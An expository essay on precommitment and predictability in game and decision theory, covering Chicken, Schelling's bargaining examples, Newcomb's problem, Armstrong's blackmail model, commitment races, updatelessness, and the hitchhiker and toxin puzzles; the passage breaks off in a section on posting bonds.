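# Precommitment and predictability: can an agent be modelled as a constant, and what does that cost?

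## What it means to treat an agent as a constant

A commitment, or precommitment, is a step an agent takes before a choice to remove the other options or make them worse for itself than the one it has picked. A dieter commits himself by betting a friend that he will keep to his diet, and a general does so by burning the bridge behind his army. The idea belongs to game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and to decision theory, the study of how a single agent should choose. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Much of that power comes from predictability. Once an agent has bound itself, others may be able to treat it as a constant, entering its action into their calculations as a known, fixed value without working through its reasoning.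 Whether they are right to do this, and what the agent loses by being so predictable, are open to argument.

The usual small example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers, Anna and Ben, head towards each other along a narrow road and must each either swerve or go straight. The philosopher Bertrand Russell compared the nuclear policy of his day to this game in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*. In the table, Anna's payoff comes first.

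| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Anna goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If Ben swerves, Anna's best response is to go straight, because 4 beats 3. If Ben goes straight, her best response is to swerve, because 1 beats 0. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Chicken has two equilibria in which neither driver randomises: Anna goes straight while Ben swerves, or the reverse. The table gives no reason to expect one over the other. Both drivers swerving isn't an equilibrium, because either one could gain 1 by going straight while the other swerved.

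The game also has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which each driver chooses an action at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose Ben goes straight with probability q. Swerving then gives Anna 3(1 − q) + q = 3 − 2q on average, and going straight gives her 4(1 − q) = 4 − 4q. The two are equal when q is 1/2, so Anna then has no reason to prefer either action and may as well toss a coin. If she does, Ben is indifferent too. Each driver expects a payoff of 2, and they crash one time in four.

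Suppose Anna pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window while Ben watches. Ben can now get 1 by swerving or 0 by going straight, so he swerves, and Anna gets 4, twice what the coin toss was worth to her. Anna, who commits first, is called the leader, and Ben, who responds, is called the follower. But if Ben throws away his own wheel at the same moment, both cars go straight and each driver gets 0.

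Schelling illustrated that last outcome with two people bargaining by post. An offer binds its author when he signs it, but the other side learns of it only on delivery. If the letters cross, each party has bound himself to a price that the other can no longer accept, and no sale takes place. The advantage may well go to a party who cannot receive mail and whose opponent knows it, since no letter can deter him from signing his own.

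### Why a committed driver is easy to model

Before the wheel goes out of the window, Ben struggles to predict what Anna will do. Her action depends on what she expects of him, which depends on what she thinks he expects of her. If she assumes that Ben will swerve, she goes straight. If she thinks Ben has assumed the same about her, she expects him to go straight, so she swerves. If she reasons one step further, she goes straight again. Ben's forecast flips with every step of reasoning he attributes to her, and no step is obviously the last.

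Schelling found the same regress in ordinary bargaining, where one person concedes because he believes the other will not: "He thinks I will because he thinks I think he thinks so". Looking for an equilibrium doesn't end the regress for Ben either, because there are three and he would need to know which one Anna has in mind.

After the wheel goes, all of this drops out. Ben writes "straight" where Anna's reasoning used to be and compares 1 with 0.

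The simplification also applies to much larger games. *Noncooperative dynamics in election interference* (2019) models a contest in which each player chooses a whole course of action over a period of time. Finding one's own best course normally means solving for the opponent's as well. If one player credibly commits to a course for the entire period, the other can take that course as given and solve only an optimal control problem, which means finding the best way to steer a system over time. According to the paper, the committed player must let the other know about the commitment, directly or indirectly, and the other must have good reason to believe it. Its example is Dead Hand, a Soviet system for automatically launching a full nuclear strike on the United States if it detected an attack. Carrying out the strike would have been ruinous for both countries, but automating it made the commitment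 believable.

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, gave the classic account of why anyone would want to be this easy to predict. A player making a strategic move aims to set up a mode of behaviour for themselves that leaves the other player "a simple maximization problem" whose best solution for that player is also the best outcome for the mover. The mover must also stop the other player from doing the same thing first. In games where the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide, a player therefore benefits from having their behaviour found out, provided they have constrained it in the right way. The opposite holds in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A penalty taker, for example, doesn't want the goalkeeper to know which corner they will aim for. Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate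 school while he was reading reviews of the founding treatise of game theory.

The saving in effort goes mostly to the follower. Anna still has to forecast what Ben will do. Schelling insisted that the follower keeps all of his original freedom of choice, so the leader wins only by changing what the follower expects. But Anna's forecast is now much easier, because she only needs to know that Ben has seen that her wheel is gone and that he prefers 1 to 0. If he is drunk, or would rather die than lose, they will both die because she can no longer swerve.

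### Binding by making the alternative worse

A missing steering wheel removes an option completely, but few commitments do. *Credible Commitments* sorts the methods into reducing one's freedom of action, manipulating one's future payoffs and manipulating risk. Schelling gave a similar list: a driver can go too fast to stop in time, someone with different incentives can take over the decision, or a player can arrange to suffer for backing down. He then observed that any such commitment can usually be modelled as the player visibly and irreversibly lowering some of his own payoffs.

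His worked example has two players, Row and Column. Column moves first and picks I or II, and Row then picks i or ii. Row's payoff is listed first.

| | Column picks I | Column picks II |
|---|---|---|
| **Row picks i** | 2, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **Row picks ii** | 0, 1 | 5, 2 |

If Row does nothing beforehand, Column picks I, knowing that Row will answer with i. Column gets 5 and Row gets 2. If Row first attaches a fine of 5 to choosing i, Row's payoffs from i drop to −3 and −4, so ii is better for Row whatever Column does. Column can then get 1 from I or 2 from II, so Column picks II and Row gets 5. The fine lowered two of Row's possible payoffs and raised none, yet it increased what Row actually received from 2 to 5.

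In Chicken, Anna would swerve if Ben went straight, because swerving earns her 1 instead of 0. Any fine above 1 on swerving removes this incentive, and Ben can treat her as if the wheel were gone. A smaller fine can be worse for her than none. With a fine of one half, the coin-toss equilibrium changes so that Ben must go straight three times in four to keep Anna indifferent between swerving and going straight, and her expected payoff falls from 2 to 1. Schelling made the general point that a penalty too small to control the later choice is just a loss the player imposes on himself.

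Schelling's example of a house sale shows another weakness of fines. A house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows both numbers, so he won't believe the buyer who simply says that $16,000 is his limit. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000 the house would cost him $22,000, which is more than it is worth to him, so he won't buy. The seller takes the $16,000, unless he has already bound himself to $19,000. But Schelling noticed that the seller can also offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses, in which case the third party collects nothing. A contract with someone who can release the buyer shifts the bargaining to that person, and it binds the buyer only to the extent that that person is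 hard to reach or persuade.

### Newcomb's problem

Ben forecasts Anna's action by looking at her car. Philosophers have also studied cases with a predictor, meaning someone or something that forecasts an agent's choice and acts on that forecast before the agent chooses. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first analysed in print in 1969.

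An open box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A player may take the closed box alone or take both. Earlier, a predictor with a nearly perfect record forecast the player's choice. It put the million in the closed box if it forecast that the player would take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty. The player knows all this, and the contents can no longer change.

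Two-boxers, who would take both boxes, reason that the money is either there or not, and that in either case both boxes hold $1,000 more than one. One-boxers argue that each choice is evidence of what the predictor forecast. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, players who take one box average $990,000 and players who take both average $11,000. By the same calculation, taking one box yields more on average whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent.

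According to *Pre-Commitment*, a wiki entry on the online rationality forum LessWrong, two-boxers typically accept that a player could have secured the million by committing before the forecast, but hold that afterwards it is too late. One-boxers tend to answer that no earlier step was necessary, because a player who takes one box will find the million there. The entry also distinguishes whether a commitment earns the million, which depends on whether the predictor can read it, from whether it binds, which depends on whether the player follows through. A player who took both boxes after the predictor had forecast one would leave with $1,001,000, but a nearly perfect predictor, by definition, almost never makes that mistake.

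### Fixed, known and cheap to work out

When Anna throws away her wheel, her action becomes fixed, Ben learns what it will be, and he can work it out with almost no effort. These three things happen at once, which is probably why discussions of commitment so often treat them as one, but they are easy to separate.

Suppose Anna throws the steering wheel out on the far side of the car, at night. Her action is as fixed as before, but Ben doesn't see it, so he tosses his coin. Anna gets 4 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 2, the same as without committing. The chance of a crash has doubled to one in two, and Ben's average has dropped from 2 to 0.5 because he is acting as if she might still swerve.

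Others can also know what an agent will do when the agent has done nothing to fix the action. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor correctly foresees the player's choice, although the player has made no commitment. Similarly, if Anna still has her wheel but has gone straight in all two hundred of her past games, Ben may correctly predict that she will go straight in the next one, even though she could turn.

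An agent can also be predictable without having committed to anything. Once Anna has thrown away her steering wheel, Ben is very easy to predict because his choice is so simple that Anna can work it out in her head. A committed agent can also be hard to predict. Suppose Anna hands her steering to a device that goes straight if a certain digit of pi is odd, and nobody has ever computed that digit. What the car will do is already determined, and Ben may read the whole design, but he can't compute the digit before the cars meet. To him, the device is as unpredictable as a coin toss. How much this matters depends on how much computing the predictor can do.

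LessWrong makes a related distinction between formal and effective precommitment. Formal precommitment means taking specific, legible steps, such as making a public promise, depositing money or rewriting one's own source code. Effective precommitment is the idea that in a deterministic universe every agent is already bound to whatever it will in fact do, and that someone who knew its state in enough detail could predict the action. On this view, formal precommitment differs only in being easier to predict. That may be the right way to look at an agent facing a predictor that sees everything, but it doesn't help Ben much, because he cannot observe Anna's state in that detail while driving. If everyone's action is always fixed, calling an action fixed no longer distinguishes the driver without a wheel from any other driver, and Ben cares only about what he can find out and how much work that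 takes. He can usefully treat Anna as a constant only if her action will not change, he knows what it is, and he can learn it without rerunning her deliberation.

### A constant action and a constant policy

A policy is a rule for what to do in each circumstance, and an agent can keep its policy constant while its actions vary. A thermostat set to 20 degrees, for example, switches the heater on and off all day without changing its rule. Schelling drew this distinction by contrasting the ordinary commitment, which fixes a course of action, with the threat, which fixes a course of reaction.

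In Chicken, committing to a policy can produce an outcome that committing to a single action cannot. Suppose Ben moves first and Anna sees his move before she responds. If she just responds as well as she can, Ben goes straight, she swerves, and she gets 1. Now suppose she has bound herself beforehand to copy him. Ben gets 3 if he swerves and 0 if he goes straight, so he swerves, she does too, and both get 3. If she had instead bound herself to swerve whatever he did, he would have gone straight.

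The gap is wider in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) sets out a framework of commitment games, in which players make commitments before they act, and notes that no unilateral, unconditional commitment leads to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If a player is bound to cooperate unconditionally, the other can safely exploit him, but a commitment to cooperate if and only if the other does gives the other a reason to cooperate. The paper also points out that conditional commitments have a practical drawback, because they require agents to reveal their commitment strategies or the source code that embodies them.

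Policies can also govern what an agent tells others. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) considers a state that commits in advance to a rule for when it will make a costly display to an adversary. Unlike burning a bridge, this commitment leaves the state free to fight or back down if challenged. It removes the state's discretion over its signals instead. Without such a rule, the display must cost enough that a weaker state would not copy it. The rule gives the display its meaning, so the state can convey the same information with less waste.

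A constant policy takes more work to model than a constant action. Ben can store "straight" as one value, but to use "she copies whatever I do" he has to run the rule once for each of his own options. This is easy with two options, but the number of rules a player might adopt grows very fast. When Schelling wrote out the full table for his small game with Row's possible commitments included, it grew from two rows and two columns to twelve rows and eight columns. For a game with three actions a side, in which Column may first commit to a column and Row may then commit to any rule of response, he put the number of columns at more than a googol, a 1 followed by a hundred zeros. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) finds similar growth. It treats a commitment as a cut that removes branches from the tree of possible moves, and adding a branch for every possible cut makes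 the tree exponentially larger. Commitment can therefore make the last stage of a game very simple while greatly enlarging the earlier stage, where players choose what to commit to.

### The claim and the objection

The argument for treating committed agents as constants is that a visibly committed agent is as easy to model as a fixed answer, because others can treat its action or policy as known without working through its reasoning.

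An agent's decision variable is the choice it has yet to make. The objection is that while this variable remains in the problem, the agent can renege, meaning act against its commitment when the time comes, so others are wrong to enter the promised action as a fixed value.

Defenders of the claim and of the objection agree about a driver with no steering wheel, because she has no decision variable left. They disagree about agents who can still choose otherwise. The house buyer could still pay $17,000 and accept the forfeit. The player in Newcomb's problem can take both boxes, whatever he resolved the day before, and a traveller who has promised to pay for a ride may see no reason to pay once it is over. Fines are an intermediate case. If Anna must pay 2 for swerving, she can still swerve. A defender of the claim will say that this makes no difference to Ben, since she would be foolish to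 do it. A defender of the objection will reply that Ben is then forecasting a decision she has yet to make, based on his estimate of what swerving would cost her, so he needs to be right about the fine.

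## The blackmailer who makes his threat a fixed fact

A blackmailer often has to threaten something he would hate to do, so his victim has good reason to doubt that he will do it. Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* (2010) works through a case in which the victim nevertheless treats the threat as a fixed fact. Armstrong credited the model to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher in AI and decision theory, who had presented it at a workshop.

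The Countess of Rectitude has had an affair with Baron Chastity, who now wants money to keep quiet. Exposure would lower each of their payoffs by 100, and a payment would transfer 10 from her to him. Payoffs are listed with the Baron's first.

| | Countess pays | Countess doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Baron reveals the affair** | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| **Baron keeps silent** | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

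The Baron acts second, once he knows whether the Countess has paid. If he then picked his best action, he would keep silent either way, because talking lowers his payoff by 100 in both columns. The Countess would foresee this and keep her money. To get anything out of her, he has to commit beforehand to a policy, which Armstrong calls a tactic. She has two possible moves and he has two possible responses to each, so there are four tactics.

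| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she doesn't | She gets by paying | She gets by refusing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | reveals | silent | −110 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | reveals | reveals | −110 | −100 | −100, −100 |
| Not-a-word | silent | silent | −10 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Blackmail | silent | reveals | −10 | −100 | 10, −10 |

The Countess refuses in the first three rows. Paying an anti-blackmailer leads him to expose her, a blabbermouth will talk whatever she does, and a silent baron will keep quiet even if she doesn't pay. She does better by paying only under the blackmail tactic, where she loses 10 instead of 100. The Baron compares his payoffs of 0, −100, 0 and 10, and chooses blackmail.

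Since she pays, he never has to carry out the threat, so how much it would hurt him doesn't affect the outcome. Armstrong pointed out that the Baron could add a promise to burn down his own palace and it would change nothing, provided he could still commit to it. The size of the demand is fairly arbitrary, because she would rather pay any sum below 100 than be exposed. One commenter complained that this assumes away the hard part, which is getting anyone to believe you will do something you would clearly rather not do.

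The Countess doesn't have to be certain that the Baron will carry out his threat, though. Suppose she trusts him to keep quiet if she pays, and thinks he will talk with probability r if she doesn't. She then expects to lose 100r by refusing and 10 by paying, so she pays whenever r is above 0.1. If he might talk even after taking the money, she pays only if doing so lowers the probability of his talking by more than 0.1. Treating his threat as fixed saves her from estimating these probabilities, but a rough forecast would often lead her to the same choice.

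### Superior epistemic vantage

The Baron's choice of tactic depends on how the Countess will respond, and her response depends on what she expects of him. This looks like the regress Ben faced before Anna threw away her steering wheel. The Baron escapes it by assuming, for each tactic he considers, that the Countess would correctly see him as someone who has that tactic.

Armstrong also wrote the two players as short programs that can read each other's source code. If the Countess's program is given the Baron's tactic, it treats that tactic as fixed and works out her best response. Otherwise, it runs the Baron's program until it finds his tactic. The Baron's program checks that hers will treat his tactic as fixed, then runs her program four times, with a different tactic each time, and picks the tactic that earns him most. Each run ends quickly because her program has been given a tactic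 and doesn't need to run his. So if the Countess starts with no information, her program runs his, his runs hers four times and returns "blackmail", and she pays.

Yudkowsky calls the Baron's position a superior epistemic vantage. The Countess sees his decision as a fact she cannot influence. Because he knows this, he can test each tactic on his model of her before choosing one. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has the same advantage, because the player has to take its rule for filling the closed box as given.

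A commenter objected that "epistemic", which refers to knowledge, is the wrong word for this advantage. That seems right, since Armstrong noted that both programs end up with correct models of each other. The Countess knows exactly what the Baron will do, but she uses this knowledge only to decide whether to pay, while he uses his knowledge of her to choose the situation she must respond to.

Two agents can't have this advantage over each other. For the Baron's calculation to be right, the Countess must take each tactic he tries as given. If she also ran through her own policies, assuming that he would take each one as given, at least one of the two people would be wrong, because each would be adjusting to the other while believing that the other had stopped adjusting.

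The Baron may himself face a fixed threat, however, if the Countess's brother, the Archduke of Respectability, announces that he will shoot the Baron for adopting either the blackmail or the blabbermouth tactic. If the Baron must take this as fixed, he picks one of the two harmless tactics and everyone gets 0. Another commenter thought the Archduke didn't need the Baron to treat his threat as fixed, since he could make exposing the Countess unacceptable to the Baron and let both of them know it. But that helps only if it stops the Baron from committing to blackmail. If the Baron is already perfectly bound to his threat, the Countess will pay, so he will never have to expose her and be shot for it.

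### Armstrong's caveats

In a footnote, Armstrong called his own argument "a lie" because the true version would be tedious to spell out. The Countess may speculate about the Baron deciding otherwise, as long as both know that this will never affect her choice, and she may have a dozen other options if both know that she can't use them. Armstrong withdrew an earlier argument that two players with this advantage would get stuck in an endless loop, since it applied only to certain naive programs. He also removed the lines that inferred that a belief was true because the believer was rational, an inference that Gödel's results on the limits of formal proof rule out. His two programs are rational with each other, but he warned that they perform badly against other kinds of agents and may run forever.

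Yudkowsky made a more basic correction in the comments. He wrote that the model shows only that a countess designed in a particular way can be blackmailed. A countess might decide not to pay, whatever the Baron does, and if his reasoning then fails to end the way he wants, that is his problem. Yudkowsky thought the most likely resolution was to "respond to offers, not to threats". Armstrong answered that nobody yet had a decision procedure that reliably did this, so every agent anyone could then design shared the countess's supposed defect. He also held that a countess who can decide to stop treating the Baron's tactic as fixed was never really treating it as fixed.

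This exchange limits what we can conclude from the model. The Baron wins because Armstrong designed the Countess to take the Baron's tactic as given, and the payoffs don't require that design.

### A countess who never pays

With the same payoffs, the Countess can instead be treated as the constant. She never pays, and the Baron chooses his tactic knowing this. Blackmail and blabbermouth each end in exposure and give him −100, while not-a-word and anti-blackmail each give him 0. He therefore does best to keep silent, and she keeps her 10.

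Another commenter found a similar symmetry in the payoffs. Exposure hurts both parties equally, so once the Countess has paid she can threaten the Baron with the same secret and take the money back. He can then threaten her again, and the money goes back and forth without end.

If the Baron isn't sure which kind of countess he faces, his threat becomes a gamble. Suppose she gives in with probability p. A threat then earns him 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100, and silence earns him 0. The threat is worth making only if p is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. The severity of the threat now matters. If carrying it out would lose him 1,000 because the threat now includes the palace, he needs her to give in more than 99 per cent of the time, although her reason to pay is no stronger than before.

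A refusal policy is risky for the Countess too, because some barons may have bound themselves without finding out anything about her. If she refuses such a baron, she loses 100 instead of 10. Suppose a fraction f of barons are like this, and the rest check first and threaten only a countess who would pay. She loses 10 per baron if she always pays and an average of 100f if she never does, so never paying is better only if fewer than one baron in ten binds himself without checking.

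In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared people who ignore threats with people who carry them out. According to a commenter on Armstrong's post, Parfit favoured ignoring threats and keeping promises in a world where everyone can see everyone else's dispositions. The Countess's figures support this when few barons are bound, because the other barons can then see that she won't pay.

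### Can anyone commit first?

Most of the comments on *The Blackmail Equation* concern timing. A commenter named FAWS asked what would stop the Countess from having already committed never to respond to blackmail. Someone replied, "Who precommits first wins." If the Baron has already committed to revealing the affair if she refuses, and she learns of this, her later refusal won't stop him. Her commitment protects her only if he knows about it before he makes his threat. So if all commitments are public and the Baron still threatens her, she must not have committed in time.

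Vladimir Nesov rejected the idea that anyone can commit first. He argued that an agent's source code already determines what it will do in every situation, including how it will respond to other agents' announcements. The agent can discover this about itself or tell others, but it can't make it true by committing. It may even turn out to ignore announcements of commitment altogether. On this view, the Baron who "commits" is only revealing how he was already disposed to act.

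One commenter replied that agents can change their code, just as a programmer edits a file and runs the new version. The Baron could even destroy every copy of his old program, and the Countess would then face a different baron. Nesov answered that the old code still matters, because it describes the strategy that led the Baron to make the change. A countess who knows that strategy can refuse to reward it. The commenter agreed that a wise countess wouldn't pay a baron who had rewritten himself to blackmail her, and that the Baron would foresee this and not bother, but maintained that the Baron could make the change if he wanted to.

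FAWS gave the other reply, which explained what "first" should mean. One party wins if it can make the other learn of its commitment before the other can commit. The date of the commitment does not matter in itself. During the argument, FAWS and Nesov found that they had also been using "before" differently. FAWS meant that a person might follow one strategy at ten o'clock, make a decision at half past, and follow another at eleven. Nesov had thought FAWS meant that a decision could change a fact about what would happen at eleven.

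Nesov's position resembles LessWrong's effective precommitment and has the same drawback, since the Countess can't respond to a fact she hasn't learned. FAWS's version also fits Armstrong's programs better. The Countess's program looks for the Baron's tactic and accepts it once found, while his never looks for a policy of hers that it must accept. This difference, rather than timing, gives the two players an order.

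### Commitment races

If the agent whose commitment becomes known first gets its way, every agent has a reason to commit quickly. People who study these problems call the result a commitment race.

Suppose a baron hasn't yet investigated the Countess. If he finds that she never pays, his best response is to keep silent and get 0. If he instead binds himself first, and she learns of it while she is still undecided, she pays and he gets 10. Finding out about her early could therefore leave him 10 worse off. The Countess has the same problem. She loses 10 if she learns of a bound baron while undecided, but nothing if she has visibly ruled out paying before he settles on a tactic. Each does better by committing before learning about the other, but if both do so, each gets −100.

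The pressure applies to thinking as well as looking. An agent that reasons carefully about an opponent may work out what the opponent has committed to, and if it always gives its best response to what it knows, it will then give in. So it has an incentive to commit early, when it understands the situation least. Together the two agents would gain by learning more before committing, but each fears that the other won't wait.

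Even commitments meant to be fair can conflict. Suppose Ada and Leo must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing. Ada can use all of it, but Leo has no use for more than $50. One standard rule, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of their gains and gives them $50 each. Another, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each the same fraction of the most they could use. Here that fraction is two thirds, so Ada gets about $67 and Leo about $33. If Ada has committed to reject anything less than the second rule gives her, and Leo anything less than the first gives him, they are demanding about $117 between them and will get nothing, even though each was only trying not to be cheated.

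Ruinous fights over threats are admittedly uncommon among people. Reputation probably explains much of this, since a victim who pays once invites more threats. People are also bad at binding themselves to do terrible things. An agent that can rewrite its own code, as an advanced AI system might, would find such binding easier.

Another objection is that the threatened party can refuse to look. A countess who leaves the Baron's letters unopened can't be influenced by them, much as Schelling's bargainer gained by being unable to receive mail. But by refusing to look, she commits herself to acting on her existing guess about the Baron, and if he has made a similar decision about her, the collision is still possible.

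### Policies that respond to other commitments

A baron could avoid the collision with a rule of threatening only a countess who would pay. He gets 10 from a payer, leaves a refuser alone, and never has to expose himself. But a countess who knows this rule has every reason to become a refuser, and then he gets 0. A baron who expects this may prefer to commit to the threat without first checking whether she would pay. The more readily an agent's policy adjusts to other people's commitments, the less it can force them to adjust to its own. I think no rule removes this trade-off, although some make collisions much rarer.

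FAWS also suggested a conditional rule for the Countess. She would pay only blackmailers who would have threatened her even if they had known she would refuse, and she would still refuse anyone who had made himself that way to exploit her rule. When somebody objected that this left her open to any ordinary blackmailer, FAWS answered that ordinary blackmailers don't usually bother with people they know won't pay. The rule is sensible, but it requires her to know why the Baron is the way he is as well as what he will do.

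Commitments can also refer directly to other commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* traces this idea to Kalai and colleagues, who in 2010 let each player's action depend on what the others had committed to. The set of possible commitments is then recursive and may be infinite, because my rule about your commitment can refer to your rule about mine. In later work by DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), players reveal their source code, so each can respond to what the other's program will do. The paper warns that the players may implement their commitments in incompatible ways.

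A conditional commitment can also be safe to make early. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes a campaign for US states to commit to awarding all their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states make the same commitment. Signing up changes nothing about a state's elections until enough others join, so the state has no reason to wait for them. A set of such one-sided commitments can be equivalent to a single joint commitment, such as a contract.

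A bargaining agent might commit to a procedure and leave the terms open. It could promise that it and its partner will first agree on a description of the situation, then apply an accepted rule of division. This lets it commit early without fixing details it doesn't yet understand. Ada and Leo would still be stuck, because they disagree about which rule is acceptable. The promise could include an exception for a partner who offers a convincing reason to use another rule, but then someone has to specify what counts as convincing without letting clever partners exploit the exception.

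### Giving in some of the time

The Countess could pay sometimes, rather than always or never. In a post listed under LessWrong's *Blackmail / Extortion*, Mikhail Samin proposes giving in to threats just rarely enough that making them isn't profitable.

With Armstrong's numbers, that means paying with a probability below 10/11. Suppose she pays nine times in ten, at random. If the Baron threatens her, he gains an average of 9 from her payments and loses an average of 10 from exposure, for a net loss of 1. A baron who checks first will leave her alone. If she meets one who is already committed, she loses 19 on average, 9 in payments and 10 from exposure.

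| Countess's policy | Cost against a baron who checks first | Cost against a baron already bound | Costs less than always paying if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 10 | 10 | – |
| Never pay | 0 | 100 | fewer than 1 baron in 10 is bound |
| Pay nine times in ten | 0 | 19 | fewer than 10 barons in 19 are bound |

The mixed policy deters the same barons as outright refusal and leaves the target much better off when deterrence fails. It also gives the Baron no reason to commit early, because her probability of paying is the same whether he committed yesterday or ten years ago.

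The same method works for dividing money. Suppose two people must split $10, and one of them demands $6 or no deal. If the other thinks $5 is fair, she can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that he gets slightly less than $5 on average. If he sincerely believes $6 is fair, they still reach a deal about five times in six, whereas they would always get nothing if both were rigidly committed to their own figures.

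The weak point is that the Countess has to know the Baron's payoffs. If he would lose only 50 from exposure, threats become profitable once she pays more than five times in six, and her policy of paying nine times in ten would earn him an average of 4 per threat. If she doesn't know what he would lose, never paying is the safer way to deter him. She also has to refuse whenever the random draw requires it, even though paying at that moment would save her 90.

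### Doubts about updatelessness

Some decision theorists hope that agents can avoid the race by being updateless. Before it learns its circumstances, an updateless agent chooses the policy it expects to do best on average, and then keeps to it. It can still respond to what it learns, but only in the ways the policy provides for. An updateless countess who judged refusal the best policy would still refuse after the Baron's letter arrived, without having taken any separate step to bind herself.

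Martín Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, doubts that this is enough. He grants that updatelessness is exactly right for an agent that wants to do as well as possible as judged by its initial beliefs. But he expects updateless agents to do worse on average in complex environments, because their initial beliefs can trap them and because they will fail to coordinate more often. Soto reports that Yudkowsky expects superintelligent agents to be clever enough to avoid commitment races. Soto agrees that such agents will probably solve many tasks that now look impossible, but he doesn't think avoiding commitment races is necessarily one of them.

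The Baron and the Countess show how intelligent agents might still fail. Suppose the Baron believes at first that countesses always refuse a baron who backs down, and that 19 in 20 pay a baron who never backs down. Threatening without looking then seems to gain him 4.5 on average, so he adopts that policy. The Countess believes that only one baron in 20 never backs down. Choosing between always paying and never paying, she expects to lose 10 by paying and an average of 5 by refusing, so she adopts a policy of refusing. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake. When they meet, each may learn exactly what the other will do, but both follow their policies anyway and lose 100 each.

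## The hitchhiker and the toxin: promises that can be broken later

The Baron never had to carry out his threat, because the Countess paid. But someone who makes a promise to get something usually has to keep it after he has got what he wanted, when he may no longer see any reason to.

Derek Parfit's hitchhiker is dying in the desert when a driver stops and offers to take him to town if he will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't make him pay once they arrive, but she is very good at spotting lies. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets her accuracy at 99 per cent and treats being left to die as equivalent, for him, to losing $1,000,000. If he knows he won't pay, he can get the ride only by lying, and she will almost certainly notice and drive away.

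Suppose the driver is right 99 times in 100 about both payers and non-payers. A hitchhiker who would pay loses $1,000 when she takes him and $1,000,000 when she wrongly leaves him, for an average loss of $10,990. One who wouldn't pay loses $990,000 on average. The payer does better on average as long as she is right more than about 50.03 per cent of the time.

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a stranger offer. An eccentric billionaire shows someone, here called Nora, a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that she trusts completely will check whether she does. Once the money is in her account, hours before she is due to drink, she is free to change her mind.

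Nora's difficulty is in forming the intention. If she plans to collect the money and leave the vial alone, she doesn't intend to drink it, and the scanner will show that. If she plans to form the intention tonight and drop it after midnight, she still doesn't intend to drink. Kavka concluded that people can't intend whatever they like, any more than they can believe whatever they like. To intend an act, a person needs reasons for the act itself, and Nora has no reason to drink, despite having an excellent reason to intend to. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, built a mathematical model to find her best course of action, but judged that the resulting action was irrational and that the model was therefore useless to a rational player.

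### The argument for reneging

Both stories support the same argument against relying on a promise.

1. When the time to act comes, the agent can no longer affect the benefit. The hitchhiker is already in town, and Nora either has the million or doesn't.
2. The agent can still refuse.
3. From then on, refusing is better. It saves the hitchhiker $1,000 and Nora a day of pain.
4. The agent will therefore refuse, and the other party can foresee this.
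5. So the other party can't model the agent as one who complies.

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out Kavka's reasoning in a similar way, except that Nora herself foresees tonight that tomorrow she will have no good reason to drink and a substantial reason not to. She can't intend to do what she believes is fundamentally irrational, so the scanner won't detect an intention to drink and she can't win the money.

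If this argument is right, the driver can still treat the hitchhiker as a constant, but his promise has no effect on which constant he is. She can enter "refuses" for him as easily as Ben entered "straight" for Anna.

### What "can" means

In town, with a cash machine in front of him, the hitchhiker is physically able to pay or to walk away, so the driver can't use his physical abilities to predict which he will do. She needs to know which actions are compatible with how he makes decisions. He will never pay if he always does whatever is best for him from that moment on, but he will never refuse if he always keeps his promises.

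The argument for reneging shows only that the hitchhiker is physically able to break his promise. To conclude that he will break it, we must also assume that he always does what is best for him from then on, which many people don't do. A hitchhiker who reliably keeps promises still has a decision to make in town, and the driver can be right to treat the result as known.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare such cases to two working calculators on opposite sides of the world, which will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048. If the driver has an accurate model of how the hitchhiker decides, her forecast and his later choice are like the two calculators' answers. He can't sensibly hope that she will predict in the desert that he pays and that he will then refuse in town. He still has to make the decision, though, and until he does, he doesn't know which action he will take, so it makes sense for him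 to consider both.

The comparison fails if his way of deciding changes during the drive. He might sincerely intend to pay and then, without having planned it, become someone who doesn't. He would get the ride and keep the money. Nora would also do best if she changed her mind just after midnight without having planned to, but if she were counting on that change, she wouldn't intend to drink.

### Posting a bond

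One answer to the argument is to add a penalty for refusing. In Newcomb's problem, the only reason to take the second box is the $1,000 inside it. A player who would lose more than $1,000 by taking it does better to leave it, so a predictor who knows about the penalty can safely put the million in the other box.

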